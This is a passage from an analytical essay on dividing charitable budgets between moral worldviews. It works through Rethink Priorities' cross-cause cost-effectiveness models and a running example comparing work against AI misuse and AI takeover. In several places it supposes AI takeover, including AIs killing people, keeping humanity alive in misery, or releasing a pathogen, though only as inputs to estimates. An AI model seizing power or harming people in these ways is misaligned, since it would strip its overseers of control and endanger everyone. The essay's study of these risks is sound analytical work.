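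In another of Sempere's examples, every animal but one koala has died, and a funder with a fixed animal budget spends all of it on the koala. A different commenter replies that buckets should be defined by values rather than causes. People who care about animals usually care about humans too, and would move on to helping humans. In the running example, the $60 million likewise belongs to the present-generation view rather than to misuse work as such, so it should go to takeover work if the funder came to believe that takeover would kill nearly everyone and that misuse was easy to contain.

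Sempere also doubted that Open Philanthropy's funder would knowingly pass up gains for every cause, since the money essentially came from one source. Funding is less concentrated now. Berger reports that donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million in 2025, and different donors may really disagree about values. Resources also cross between areas. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), returns from those investments could pay for malaria nets, but this isn't necessarily the result of a bargain between worldviews.

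### Judgment or maximization?

A further objection is that people simply choose the shares. Open Philanthropy said in 2018 that its allocations would require many deep judgment calls, and Coefficient Giving still has no precise formula. Someone also has to decide which worldviews get a share. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy didn't include the view that charity begins at home, and felt torn about one centred on economic growth. The current list includes a worldview for scientific and technological progress. With equal shares, adding a fourth worldview would cut each of the original three from 33% to 25%, even if nobody had changed their mind about them.

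MEC also depends on judgment, because someone has to supply the credences and the exchange rate between moral views. If buckets are set by credence, misjudging the credence in longtermism by ten percentage points misplaces $10 million of the $100 million. Under MEC, the same mistake doesn't change the allocation in the example, but a mistaken exchange rate can misplace the entire budget.

Sempere suspects that a funder would satisfy its own preferences better by maximizing a single measure of value than by dividing the money and letting the sides negotiate. In the discussion, a defender of buckets replies that the results become less appealing as a funder gets closer to pure maximization. Sempere answers that we can restrain maximization in other ways, such as refusing to commit fraud or pursuing the goal less intensely. That is true, so the dangers of maximization don't by themselves justify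 worldview diversification. But those restraints don't prevent swamping, because a maximizer who accepted them would still give all $100 million to takeover work.

Someone who uses MEC but distrusts longtermist estimates can reduce them. In the example, with a credence of 0.4 in longtermism, the figures for future lives would have to shrink by a factor of about 490,000 before misuse work ranked above takeover work. Most people who distrust the estimates couldn't justify so precise and extreme a discount, yet they would still refuse to base the whole budget on them. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan suits that attitude better than allocation by credibility alone, because it lets higher stakes increase a worldview's share without letting them decide the whole budget. The size of that increase is also a matter of judgment.

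## The 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model and its AI projects

A funder that relies on judgment can still use a model to find out which of its guesses matter most. In 2023, a year before its Moral Parliament Tool, Rethink Priorities released a model that compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk in a single unit, disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. One DALY is the loss of a year of healthy life. Using this unit requires the kind of common scale that Coefficient Giving rejects. Earlier models had made similar comparisons, but Rethink Priorities paid unusual attention to uncertainty.

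### How the model works

Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, such as the yearly risk of extinction in each future era. The model draws a random value from every range, calculates a result, and repeats this 150,000 times. For existential risk work, the model also determines at random whether the project makes any difference in each run. In most runs it makes no difference, either because no catastrophe was coming or because the project failed to stop it. In a few runs it saves humanity, and in some it backfires and causes extinction.

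By default, the model counts benefits over a thousand years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. If users extend the horizon, the model has humanity eventually spread through space in all directions at a constant speed, so the number of star systems reached grows with the cube of time. Long-run expected value then depends most on the time until extinction and the speed of expansion. Even a remote chance of fast expansion makes existential risk work look extremely cost-effective, the kind of result that worries critics of fanaticism.

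With a long horizon, the estimated value of this work also swings between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, because it depends on a few rare outcomes. In the running example, takeover work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so a set of 150,000 runs would contain 1.5 successes on average, and about 22% of sets would contain none. If the work can also backfire, one backfire in a run with an enormous future can make the average negative.

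The swings show how much of the expected value comes from rare combinations of extreme guesses. They don't show that it is unknowable, since the estimates settle down after billions of runs. Rethink Priorities also warns that the model draws most quantities independently. If safety work is most likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would expand fastest, its expected value could be massively negative. Such a correlation is plausible for AI, since very rapid progress could speed up expansion and leave safety researchers less time to notice their mistakes.

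### Two projects on misalignment

*Rethink Priorities cross cause cost effectiveness model* discusses two AI projects, a small one and a "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion. Both address misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, so both are closest to takeover work. The default assumption is that the small project cuts existential risk by between 1 and 55 in a million. The megaproject has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it helps and a 30% chance that it backfires, which gives it about a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm overall.

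One commenter thought $8 billion should buy better odds. The team replied that alignment might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or easy enough that the money isn't needed. Even if the problem falls between these extremes, someone has to persuade AI developers to adopt the solution. These are reasonable grounds for low odds, but they don't support any exact figure. The team had hoped to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but couldn't agree on them and now advises users to put very little trust in them. Rethink Priorities has since built a successor for its Cross-Cause Fund.

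The discussion mentions no AI project aimed at misuse. The nearest counterpart is work on biological risks. When one user ran the model with its default settings, a portfolio of biorisk projects averted 132 DALYs per $1,000 and the AI megaproject averted 154, compared with 21 for a charity that just meets GiveWell's standard. The gap between 132 and 154 means little because so few runs showed any effect from either project.

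The two scores also have different origins. Over a thousand years, much of the value of biorisk work comes from preventing disasters that humanity would survive. Another user set expansion to 90% of the speed of light and the future to 100 million years, but never saw the small biorisk project avert more than about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. The team explained that extinction from a pathogen was so unlikely under those settings that the sample probably contained no case of it. When a team member raised that probability, the project's estimates became very large.

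Takeover fits the model less well. The model covers extinction and smaller catastrophes but no other outcome as bad as extinction, so no single entry for takeover gives the right answer on both the longtermist and present-generation views. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone. A funder who enters only the takeovers that kill everyone as extinctions leaves out three-quarters of the cases in which humanity loses its future. Entering every takeover as an extinction solves this for a longtermist, but it doubles the expected death toll from half of humanity to all of it. That would make takeover work look twice as good on the present-generation view.

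### Counting only the next few generations

Some people argue that work on existential risk would be the best use of money even if the distant future didn't count. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes a test of this claim by Laura Duffy, Clatterbuck's colleague at Rethink Priorities. Duffy counted only the next 120 to 180 years, or roughly three generations, and assumed that population and quality of life would stay about the same.

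The results depend mostly on how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk a project removes per billion dollars. Researchers in the field typically say that an effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 per billion. Duffy found that projects expected to remove fewer than 1.5 are within a factor of ten of malaria nets in cost-effectiveness. Stronger projects are 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as nets, and exceed that range only in scenarios that Duffy considered implausible.

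Some of the weaker results arise because a project could backfire and raise the risk. In one of the more cautious scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk and, if it does, only a 55% chance of lowering it. Clatterbuck concludes that a project can still be cost-effective at these odds if it removes a great deal of risk when it works, but that for more realistic projects the chance of backfire is extremely important.

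In the running example, takeover work removes 1 basis point of risk per billion dollars, just below Duffy's dividing line. It saves 40,000 living people, compared with 25,000 for nets. Misuse work saves 80,000, which could come from a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping a disaster that kills 800 million. That is 10 basis points per billion, but of a catastrophe with a fifth as many expected deaths as a takeover. If takeover work removed 2 basis points, it would save as many living people as misuse work. The researchers' estimates span a factor of 100, so a present-generation funder can't use them to decide which risk to put first.

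Governments may not have to choose between misuse and takeover work. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, a government funds a safety measure if its citizens value the reduction in risk at more than the measure costs. Suppose a country has 340 million people and its government will spend $10 million to prevent one death. At the example's rates, $1 billion of misuse work prevents 34,000 deaths among its citizens, a benefit of $340 billion, and $1 billion of takeover work has a benefit of $170 billion. The government should fund both, and the ranking would matter only after returns had fallen more than a hundredfold.

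Some longtermists want governments to base their catastrophe policy on this kind of analysis. They argue that voters could accept it and that it would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. This is an attractive way around the moral disagreement, but a foundation with $100 million can't use it because its money will run out long before the good opportunities do.

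### Does a dangerous future weaken the case for saving it?

It seems natural that the higher the risk of extinction, the more important it is to reduce it. Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, challenges the claim that reducing it has astronomical value, and the problem is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. Getting through the present century is then worth v / r in expectation, counting this century and all later ones. If a project lowers this century's risk by an amount d, its value is

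d × v / r.

If the extinction risk per century, r, is high, preventing extinction this century is worth little, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 50 years of human existence if r is 0.2%, but only six months if r is 20%. If a project instead removes a fixed fraction of this century's risk, its value doesn't depend on r, and removing all of the risk is worth only one century.

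People who think AI is very dangerous can avoid this conclusion if the danger is temporary. Bernard's *Charting the precipice* (2023) examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the present period. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* compares this hypothesis with three other paths for risk, and combines each of the four with five paths for how the value of a year changes over time. For four of the twenty resulting scenarios, the table shows the value of removing one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, measured in time in a world like today's.

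| Path of extinction risk | Each year has the same value | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | about 4 hours | about 4 months |
| Time of perils | about 3 days | about 55,000 years |

The largest figure is 110 million times the smallest. Clatterbuck's talk presents this as a difference in the value of the future, but Muñoz Morán's figures measure the value of this small cut in risk. Assuming a time of perils alone multiplies that value by 18, and assuming cubic growth alone multiplies it by about 680. Assuming both multiplies it by far more, because growth brings large benefits only if humanity lasts long enough to enjoy them.

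These assumptions can determine whether AI risk work is more cost-effective than malaria nets, but they don't necessarily affect how a longtermist ranks misuse against takeover, because both kinds of work protect the same future. If that future is 110 million times as valuable, both become 110 million times as cost-effective, and takeover work is still fifty times as cost-effective as misuse work.

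The assumptions do affect whether longtermism swamps other views. Suppose that after humanity avoids takeover, engineered pathogens still have a 20% chance of wiping it out every century. Humanity would then last four more centuries on average, with 40 billion future lives at ten billion per century. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, takeover work would save 400,000 future lives instead of 50 billion. If we keep the fifty-to-one ratio, misuse work would save 8,000 future lives. Measured in lives, MEC would still favour takeover work at the funder's credence of 0.4 in longtermism, but it would favour misuse work at any credence below about 0.1. With the original figures, that threshold was less than one in a million.

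Work on misuse and work on takeover can also affect each other's value. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* points out that investing in AI alignment is worth much less if a nuclear war is coming soon, and much more if aligned AI would make that war less likely. Similarly, if aligned AI would help detect and contain pathogens, preventing takeover might end the time of perils. If pathogens would remain a danger regardless, a lasting defence against them becomes more valuable, because halving a constant risk of 20% per century raises humanity's expected survival from four more centuries to nine.

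The value of reducing a risk therefore depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts. Muñoz Morán's examples range from a law restricting computing power for AI, which the next government might overturn after five years, to an asteroid shield that works for thousands of years. In a time of perils, a reduction lasting 50 years is worth ten times as much as one lasting five, but one lasting 500 years is worth only slightly more than twice as much as one lasting 50. Muñoz Morán suspects that few effects last longer than 50 years. A safeguard that stops one company's model from helping people make pathogens may lose most of its value once a rival releases a similar model without the safeguard, whereas air filters would keep working.

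### Three kinds of risk aversion

In expected value terms, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving four billion people is as good as saving 40,000 for certain. Many people would prefer the certainty. Rethink Priorities distinguishes three reasons for caution, which have different implications for misuse and takeover.

Someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcomes gives them more weight than their probability alone would justify. This usually strengthens the case for preventing existential catastrophes. On the present-generation view, it also favours takeover work over misuse work, because a takeover would kill five times as many people as the misuse disaster in the example. Takeover work ranks above misuse work if the funder counts each death in the larger catastrophe as more than twice as bad as a death in the smaller one.

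Others are averse to making no difference or making things worse. Suppose the funder applies Buchak's example of squaring probabilities to each grant's chance of success. The 80,000 present lives from misuse work shrink to 8, and the 40,000 from takeover work shrink to 0.4. Malaria nets still count as 25,000 because their benefit is treated as certain. Misuse work's lead over takeover work grows from 2:1 to 20:1, but a present-generation funder would now support neither.

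For a longtermist, the same aversion to making no difference favors takeover work. If misuse work and takeover work protect the same future, the fifty-to-one ratio means that takeover work is fifty times as likely to save it. Squaring the probabilities raises the ratio to 2,500 to one. The aversion therefore widens the disagreement between the two moral views.

All of these figures leave out the chance that the work backfires. In Buchak's theory, the squaring applies to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, so a small chance of harm counts about double, while a small chance of success counts for almost nothing. If takeover work had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a 1 in 20 billion chance of an equally large backfire would make it worse than doing nothing. Squaring is extremely cautious, but milder versions also give more weight to a small chance of harm than to an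 equal chance of success. In the run that gave the AI megaproject 154 DALYs per $1,000, its score fell as low as −56 under some of the model's settings for risk aversion. The biorisk portfolio's score never fell below zero.

It is hard to see why a charity should care so much about whether its own grant makes the difference. If a thousand funders each refuse to pay for a small part of a programme that would probably succeed, because their own part probably won't matter, the programme never happens. Clatterbuck once found this attitude plausible but has become less inclined towards it.

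The third kind is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose probabilities are unclear. Clatterbuck became more averse to ambiguity while working on these studies, because so much of the estimated value depended on whether a chance was one in a million or one in a billion, and nobody had the information to tell which. Ambiguity aversion probably favours misuse work, because we have evidence about how pandemics spread and how well protective equipment works, but nobody has observed an AI takeover.

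Clatterbuck also ranked some possible actions by how well they do under all three kinds of risk aversion, but warned the audience that the ranking was speculative.

| Field | Does well | In between | Does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Protective equipment and air filtration | Technology for developing mRNA vaccines quickly | Searching for or engineering dangerous viruses |
| AI | Governance and evaluations | A pause in AI development | Designing and deploying new agentic capabilities |

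Protective equipment is unlikely to make a pandemic worse, and it helps even if no extinction-level pathogen ever appears. Rapid vaccine technology could save many more lives but might also make it easier to engineer viruses. Finding a dangerous virus early would allow people to prepare a vaccine, but the information could reach someone who wants to misuse it. Clatterbuck worries that an AI pause might let malicious actors get ahead.

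The biosecurity ranking is more convincing than the AI one. Clatterbuck argues elsewhere in the talk that actions are less predictable when they involve people who react to one another, and that even a law to prevent nuclear war might make war more likely. AI governance has the same problem. Weak rules could create false confidence, and strict ones could push development into countries with fewer safeguards. Evaluations that only measure a model's capabilities seem safer, although they could also create false confidence.

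The ranking doesn't compare misuse with takeover, so a funder can't use it to decide how to divide money between the two fields. It does suggest that the choice of project within each field may matter more than the division. A risk-averse funder could support air filtration and evaluations but not virus hunting, even if virus hunting had the highest expected value.

### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

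So far, the wish to avoid the worst outcomes has supported work against existential risk, but this assumes that extinction is the worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that it isn't, and that a risk-averse longtermist may therefore have reason to bring extinction closer. Pettigrew's model has four possible futures and measures value in years of extremely happy human life.

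| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donation lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises each of the other three probabilities by about 0.001% of its original size. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so the donation adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

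If the donor is risk-averse in the way Buchak's example describes, the chance of the long happy future counts as only 1 in 10 billion, while the chance of the long miserable one counts as about 2 in 10 million, which is 2,000 times as much. The donation then gains about 2 million units, nearly all from the mediocre future, but loses about 20 million from the miserable one. Doing nothing would be better, and a donation that made extinction slightly more likely would be better still. With Pettigrew's figures, raising probabilities to any power above about 1.4, not just squaring them, has the same effect.

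One might object that people can be cautious in their own lives but should maximize expected value when they act for others. Pettigrew considers two replies. The right attitude to risk might be the one a person already has, applied to moral goals instead of personal ones. Or it might reflect the attitudes of everyone the choice affects, most of whom are probably risk-averse. Many readers will take the conclusion as proof that something is wrong with longtermism's account of value or with judging acts by their consequences. Pettigrew takes no position on which lesson to draw.

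The argument's weakest assumption is that preventing extinction must make a miserable future more likely in the same proportion as a happy one. Pettigrew accepts that longtermists also try to improve the future. A grant that removed a thousandth of the chance of the long miserable future would be worth about a billion units in expectation, as much as the original donation. Under squaring, it would be worth about two billion. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for making a miserable future less likely, even though it counts against only preventing extinction.

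This changes what a risk-averse longtermist should fear from AI. A pathogen that kills everyone leads to the second-worst outcome in Pettigrew's model, but the long miserable future is vastly worse. In Pettigrew's example of that future, a small oligarchy enslaves nearly everyone, which could result from misuse if the oligarchs controlled powerful AI. A takeover could be equally bad if the AIs kept people alive in misery, so Redwood Research's reasons for expecting AIs to spare us are less reassuring than they seem. The funder would rank both the oligarchy and this kind of takeover above extinction by pathogen. Pettigrew's argument has almost no force on the present-generation view, because almost all of the misery it relies on would happen to people who don't exist yet.

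## The 2026 Cross-Cause Fund model

On May 20, 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which lets donors act on a cross-cause model without running it themselves. The fund pools donations and divides them among eight existing funds, which choose the individual grants. Two of the eight work on global health, three on animal welfare and three on catastrophic risks. The catastrophic-risk funds are Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund and Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. People who disagree with Rethink Priorities' assumptions can enter their own in the Donor Compass, a free web tool.

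The fund's model, which succeeds the 2023 model, puts AI safety and biosecurity on a single scale. In the published examples, the two rank in an order that many longtermists would not expect.

### From simulated effects to a score

Rethink Priorities starts by simulating what each fund would achieve with more money. For the catastrophic-risk funds, it measures the results in years of human life saved. It sorts the effects into six periods, from the first five years to everything after year 500, and then summarizes the simulated outcomes in eight different ways, called risk profiles. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes the main kinds:

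- *Neutral* takes the ordinary expected value.
- *Upside-sceptical* gives little or no weight to the best outcomes.
- *Downside-critical* multiplies every harm by five.
- *Combined* distrusts the best outcomes and also multiplies harms by five.
- *Weighted linear utility*, which comes in several strengths, counts benefits for less the larger they are and gives extra weight to large harms.

A worldview chooses one of these profiles. It also supplies a moral weight for each kind of effect and a discount factor for each period. The score for one kind of effect is

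score = moral weight × (value₁ × discount₁ + value₂ × discount₂ + … + value₆ × discount₆),

and a fund's total is the sum over all its effects.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* works through examples using data from March 31, 2026. The first worldview gives moral weight only to humans and is neutral about risk. Its discount factors fall from 1 in the first five years to 0.5 for years 100 to 500 and 0.1 after that. For GiveWell, the years of life saved in successive periods are 11,706, 910, 325 and 65, then zero after the first century. Weighted by the discount factors, they total about 12,900. Adding the benefits from less disability and higher incomes brings GiveWell's score to 20,024.

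The catastrophic-risk funds have values of up to about 10^32 per $1 million in the last period, because preventing extinction saves everyone who would have lived afterwards. Even with a discount factor of 0.1, that leaves a score of about 10^31. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for work on AI risk implies about 10^18 years of life for the same money, if a life lasts roughly a century. This model includes astronomical values that the default scales in Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool excluded.

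### A longtermist worldview that skips AI

Under the first worldview, a $10 million budget goes entirely to Sentinel Bio. For larger budgets, the model allocates the money in steps, each going to the fund with the highest score at that point. Each fund's score has a multiplier that starts at 1 and falls as the fund receives more money, to represent diminishing returns. Out of $100 million, biosecurity gets $60 million and nuclear security gets $40 million. The two funds start with almost equal scores, so the steps mostly alternate between them.

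| Fund | Neutral | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Longview (nuclear weapons) | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| Longview (AI) | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The AI fund receives no money in any of the published scenarios. Its neutral score is a tenth of the biosecurity fund's, so it would receive money only once the multipliers of the other two funds had fallen to about 0.1. One scenario divides $100 million among three groups of worldviews, with a credence of 0.45 in longtermism, 0.4 in a view that gives weight to animals and 0.15 in a view focused on GiveWell. Biosecurity gets $27 million, nuclear security $18 million, animal welfare $40 million and GiveWell $15 million.

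Rethink Priorities doesn't comment on this, and its *Frequently asked questions* page suggests the opposite. Asked there why the fund doesn't put 100% into AI risk, Rethink Priorities grants that pure expected value might favour doing so, but cites risk aversion and doubts about the far future as reasons not to. On the March figures, however, pure expected value gives AI nothing.

Longtermist estimates of the value of AI spending differ widely. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $100 spent on AI risk does about 5,000 times as much good as $100 spent on preparing for pandemics. In the 2026 model, the biosecurity fund does ten times as much good as the AI fund. The two comparisons differ by a factor of about 50,000, though the distant future dominates both. Part of the gap arises because Greaves and MacAskill used the cost of strengthening health systems in general, while Sentinel Bio aims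 specifically at catastrophic biological risks. AI safety also has much more money than it did in 2021, which should lower the value of the next dollar.

### Distrusting the best outcomes

The upside-sceptical profile is for people who suspect that estimates of enormous benefits rest on speculation. It puts a fund's simulated outcomes in order from worst to best and gives full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile. Between there and the 99.9th, an outcome at percentile p gets a weight of

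e^(−(ln 100 / 1.5) × (p − 97.5)).

The weight is 10% at the 98.25th percentile and 1% at the 99th. Outcomes above the 99.9th percentile get no weight. The model then divides by the average weight, about 0.98.

GiveWell's score falls by only 1% because its best outcomes are close to its typical ones. All three catastrophic-risk funds end up with negative scores. The moral weights and discount factors are unchanged, but the worldview's $10 million now goes to GiveWell.

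The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose takeover work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and a 1 in a million chance of an equally large backfire. Its expected value is still 45 billion future lives saved (50 billion minus 5 billion). But the successes are all in the top 0.001% of outcomes, which get zero weight, while the backfires are at the bottom and keep their full weight, so the score is about −5 billion. The score is negative even though the most likely outcome, by far, is that the work makes no difference. Negative scores therefore don't require the model to treat the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, which is how Rethink Priorities explains them.

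The profile also removes benefits to people alive today. Misuse work in the running example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping a disaster, so its successes, too, fall above the 99.9th percentile. A present-generation funder who adopted this profile would therefore count none of the 80,000 lives from misuse work or the 40,000 from takeover work, and would buy malaria nets instead.

This effectively ignores small probabilities. Unlike a simple threshold, it doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides the possibilities, because ranking the outcomes puts all of a grant's successes together at the top.

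Its weakness is that it drops the best outcomes but not the worst. Szabo and colleagues drop extreme moral views from both ends before averaging. If Rethink Priorities also dropped the worst outcomes, takeover work in the example would score zero, and the sceptic would be indifferent to it instead of opposed. The asymmetry has some justification, since people who raise money for a cause have more reason to exaggerate its benefits than its harms. But the harms in this model come from the same simulations as the benefits, and a one in a million chance of causing extinction is as speculative as a one in a million chance of preventing it.

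Trimming also requires choosing a cut-off. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* calls its choice of the top 2.5% a judgment call and says that a different cut-off would have produced different results.

### When scepticism does the swamping

Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.2 in the neutral worldview and 0.8 in the sceptical one. If each worldview controls a share of the $10 million equal to its credence, biosecurity gets $2 million and GiveWell gets $8 million. Under MEC, biosecurity gets everything:

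biosecurity: 0.2 × (1.12 × 10^31) − 0.8 × (5.18 × 10^29) ≈ 1.8 × 10^30
GiveWell: 0.2 × 20,024 + 0.8 × 19,796 ≈ 20,000.

Rethink Priorities takes this to show that a worldview with extreme numbers can dominate even at a low credence. It is a slightly unusual case of swamping, because the two worldviews agree about how much future people matter and disagree only about whether to trust the best outcomes. A donor who was certain of longtermism could face the same problem.

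The AI fund's scores show that swamping can also go the other way. If c is the donor's credence in the sceptical worldview, the AI fund's expected score is

(1 − c) × (1.10 × 10^30) − c × (2.71 × 10^31),

which is negative once c exceeds about 0.039. Imagine a donor choosing only between the AI fund and GiveWell, with a credence of 0.95 in the neutral worldview and 0.05 in the sceptical one. Under MEC, all the money goes to GiveWell. With credence shares, 95% of it goes to AI. The biosecurity fund's expected score stays positive until the credence in scepticism reaches about 96%.

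A sceptic who distrusts astronomical numbers can have a lot of influence under MEC, because the sceptical worldview's number for the AI fund is about 25 times the size of the neutral one. For the donor with credences of 0.2 and 0.8, the AI fund scores about −2.1 × 10^31. Taken literally, this means that keeping $1 million away from the fund would do about twelve times as much good as giving $1 million to biosecurity, and MEC would recommend campaigning against AI safety donations. Few people who distrust speculative benefits believe anything like this, which is a reason to question both the one-sided trimming and the numbers that go into it.

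### Why the AI fund scores so badly

Readers can compare the two columns of scores to estimate how much of each fund's neutral score comes from the best outcomes, which the sceptical profile removes.

| Fund | Best outcomes | All other outcomes | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | +27.6 × 10^30 | −26.5 × 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^30 |
| Biosecurity | +11.7 × 10^30 | −0.5 × 10^30 | 11.2 × 10^30 |

The AI fund's best outcomes are worth more than twice as much as the biosecurity fund's, but the AI fund ranks lower because its other outcomes are harmful on balance and cancel about 96% of that benefit. The biosecurity fund's other outcomes cancel about 4% of its benefit.

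So the ranking depends mainly on backfire. If the net harm from AI work were two-fifths smaller, the AI fund would overtake biosecurity in the neutral column. If it were 5% larger, the AI fund's score would be negative even for someone neutral about risk, and nobody knows the chance that a safety grant backfires to within 5%. Both figures also depend on rare outcomes in a simulation, which is why the 2023 model's estimates swung between positive and negative. It would be unwise to conclude much from the difference between two such large and uncertain numbers.

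It is defensible to give AI work a larger chance of backfiring than biosecurity work. Safety research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development. In the discussion of the launch, Nick Laing said that people still hotly debate whether work on AI risk has done good or harm so far. Rethink Priorities points out that AI grantmakers often try to influence policy in the same countries, where one bad intervention can damage the prospects of others. The model doesn't yet capture such interactions, so the true figure could be worse.

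The other important input is how much of the total extinction risk comes from AI, how much from biology and how much from nuclear war. Rethink Priorities says that small changes in these shares can shift significant portions of the allocation. Since all three funds protect the same future, its size drops out when we compare them, leaving

value of AI fund / value of biosecurity fund = (AI's share of risk / biology's share) × (fraction of AI risk removed / fraction of biological risk removed),

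where the fractions are net of backfire and per dollar. The ratio in the neutral column is about a tenth. If AI accounted for ten times as much extinction risk as biology, to take an illustrative figure, the AI fund would have to remove only a hundredth as large a fraction of its risk per dollar. People who think AI is the greatest danger can therefore still agree with the model's ranking, if they also think that money does very little to reduce that danger.

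If a fund's good and bad effects both grow in proportion to the risk it works on, doubling AI's share of the risk doubles both the neutral score, to 2.2 × 10^30, and the sceptical loss, to 5.4 × 10^31. A higher estimate of the danger from AI therefore makes funding AI safety look better in the neutral column and worse in the sceptical one.

The model treats diminishing returns in a similarly odd way. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it doesn't distinguish between a fund whose chance of success falls as it grows and one that becomes more likely to backfire. Both get a smaller multiplier. A smaller multiplier brings a negative score closer to zero, so an AI fund with a negative score would look less harmful if it started making riskier grants.

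### What the two funds cover

The AI and biosecurity funds don't correspond neatly to takeover and misuse. Longview's fund supports AI safety in general, and the work that the model covers includes lobbying for AI regulation. A law requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities could help against both misuse and takeover, much like the security work in the running example. Sentinel Bio works on catastrophic biological risks whether or not they involve AI, so its scope includes laboratory accidents but not cyberattacks.

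Some of the biosecurity work may also protect against AI takeover. Marcus Davis, replying to readers for Rethink Priorities, noted that AI could cause disaster by biological means, so making protective equipment widely available also addresses AI risk. Masks and air filters that help protect people from a terrorist's pathogen would also help protect them from one released by an AI system. But if an AI were willing to leave people alive, masks would do little to stop it from taking power by other means.

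Like the 2023 model, this one may undercount takeover, because its far-future values come from preventing extinction. Redwood Research guesses that three-quarters of takeovers wouldn't kill everyone. If the AI fund's estimates leave those out, a longtermist who considers every takeover about as bad as extinction should multiply the estimates by four. That would raise the fund's neutral score to 4.4 × 10^30, still less than half of the biosecurity fund's, and lower its sceptical score to about −1.1 × 10^32.

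A longtermist choosing between these two funds could reasonably take the ten-to-one ratio as weak evidence for biosecurity. It is much weaker evidence on whether misuse or takeover should come first, because each fund covers parts of both.

### An average over methods

The fund combines several aggregation methods to decide the split. At launch, the model had 14 worldviews and nine methods, including MEC, Nash bargaining and division by credence. Each method allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. Rethink Priorities assigns a credence to each method and averages the allocations. It says it had reduced the methods to six by November 2026, but the averaging works the same way. It recommends giving no method a credence above 0.5, and it prefers bargaining methods because they make it harder for one extreme view to take over the budget.

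Suppose the funder with $100 million has a credence of 0.5 in bargaining from credence shares, 0.25 in MEC measured in lives, and 0.25 in dividing the money by credence without trade. Bargaining gives everything to security work, MEC gives everything to takeover work, and division by credence gives $60 million to misuse and $40 million to takeover. The average is

security work: 0.5 × $100 million = $50 million
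takeover work: 0.25 × $100 million + 0.25 × $40 million = $35 million
misuse work: 0.25 × $60 million = $15 million.

MEC determines only a quarter of the budget, however large the longtermist numbers become. The model avoids the problem Baker raised about averaging the scores of different decision rules because it averages dollars instead, so the size of the numbers makes no difference.

The drawback is that averaging can miss better allocations. The allocation above saves 62,000 present lives and about 37.8 billion future ones. Spending $68.75 million on security work and $31.25 million on takeover work would save the same number of present lives and about 43.3 billion future ones. This change would be acceptable under both moral views, but the procedure includes no step for finding it.

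Dividing a budget among methods by credence is itself one of the methods in dispute, applied a level higher. Someone convinced by the case for MEC would ask why uncertainty about methods calls for a different rule from uncertainty about ethics. Rethink Priorities can answer that a fund has to send each dollar somewhere, and that many nearby allocations are probably as defensible as the one it publishes. That is sensible for a fund manager, but it doesn't explain why the two kinds of uncertainty should be treated differently.

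At launch, the procedure gave 46% of the money to animal welfare, leaving 54% for global health and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities attributes the large animal share to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one and results that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. It has the least confidence in the split among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, which is the part of the allocation that bears on misuse and takeover. Its *Cross-Cause Fund* warns that this split depends on highly uncertain assumptions about how much extinction risk each area poses.

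Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, reports that the first round of grants distributed a little over $700,000 following the recommended split, which assumes a budget nearly 300 times as large. Because of diminishing returns, the best way to spend $700,000 may be quite different. Under the neutral worldview, for example, $10 million goes to biosecurity alone, but $100 million is divided between biosecurity and nuclear security. Rethink Priorities replies that each gift is part of a "megadonor" whose total size determines the right split. This makes sense if the fund grows or if other donors follow the same plan. Otherwise, some of the early money goes to grants that a small fund should have left until later.

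### How much should the years after 500 count?

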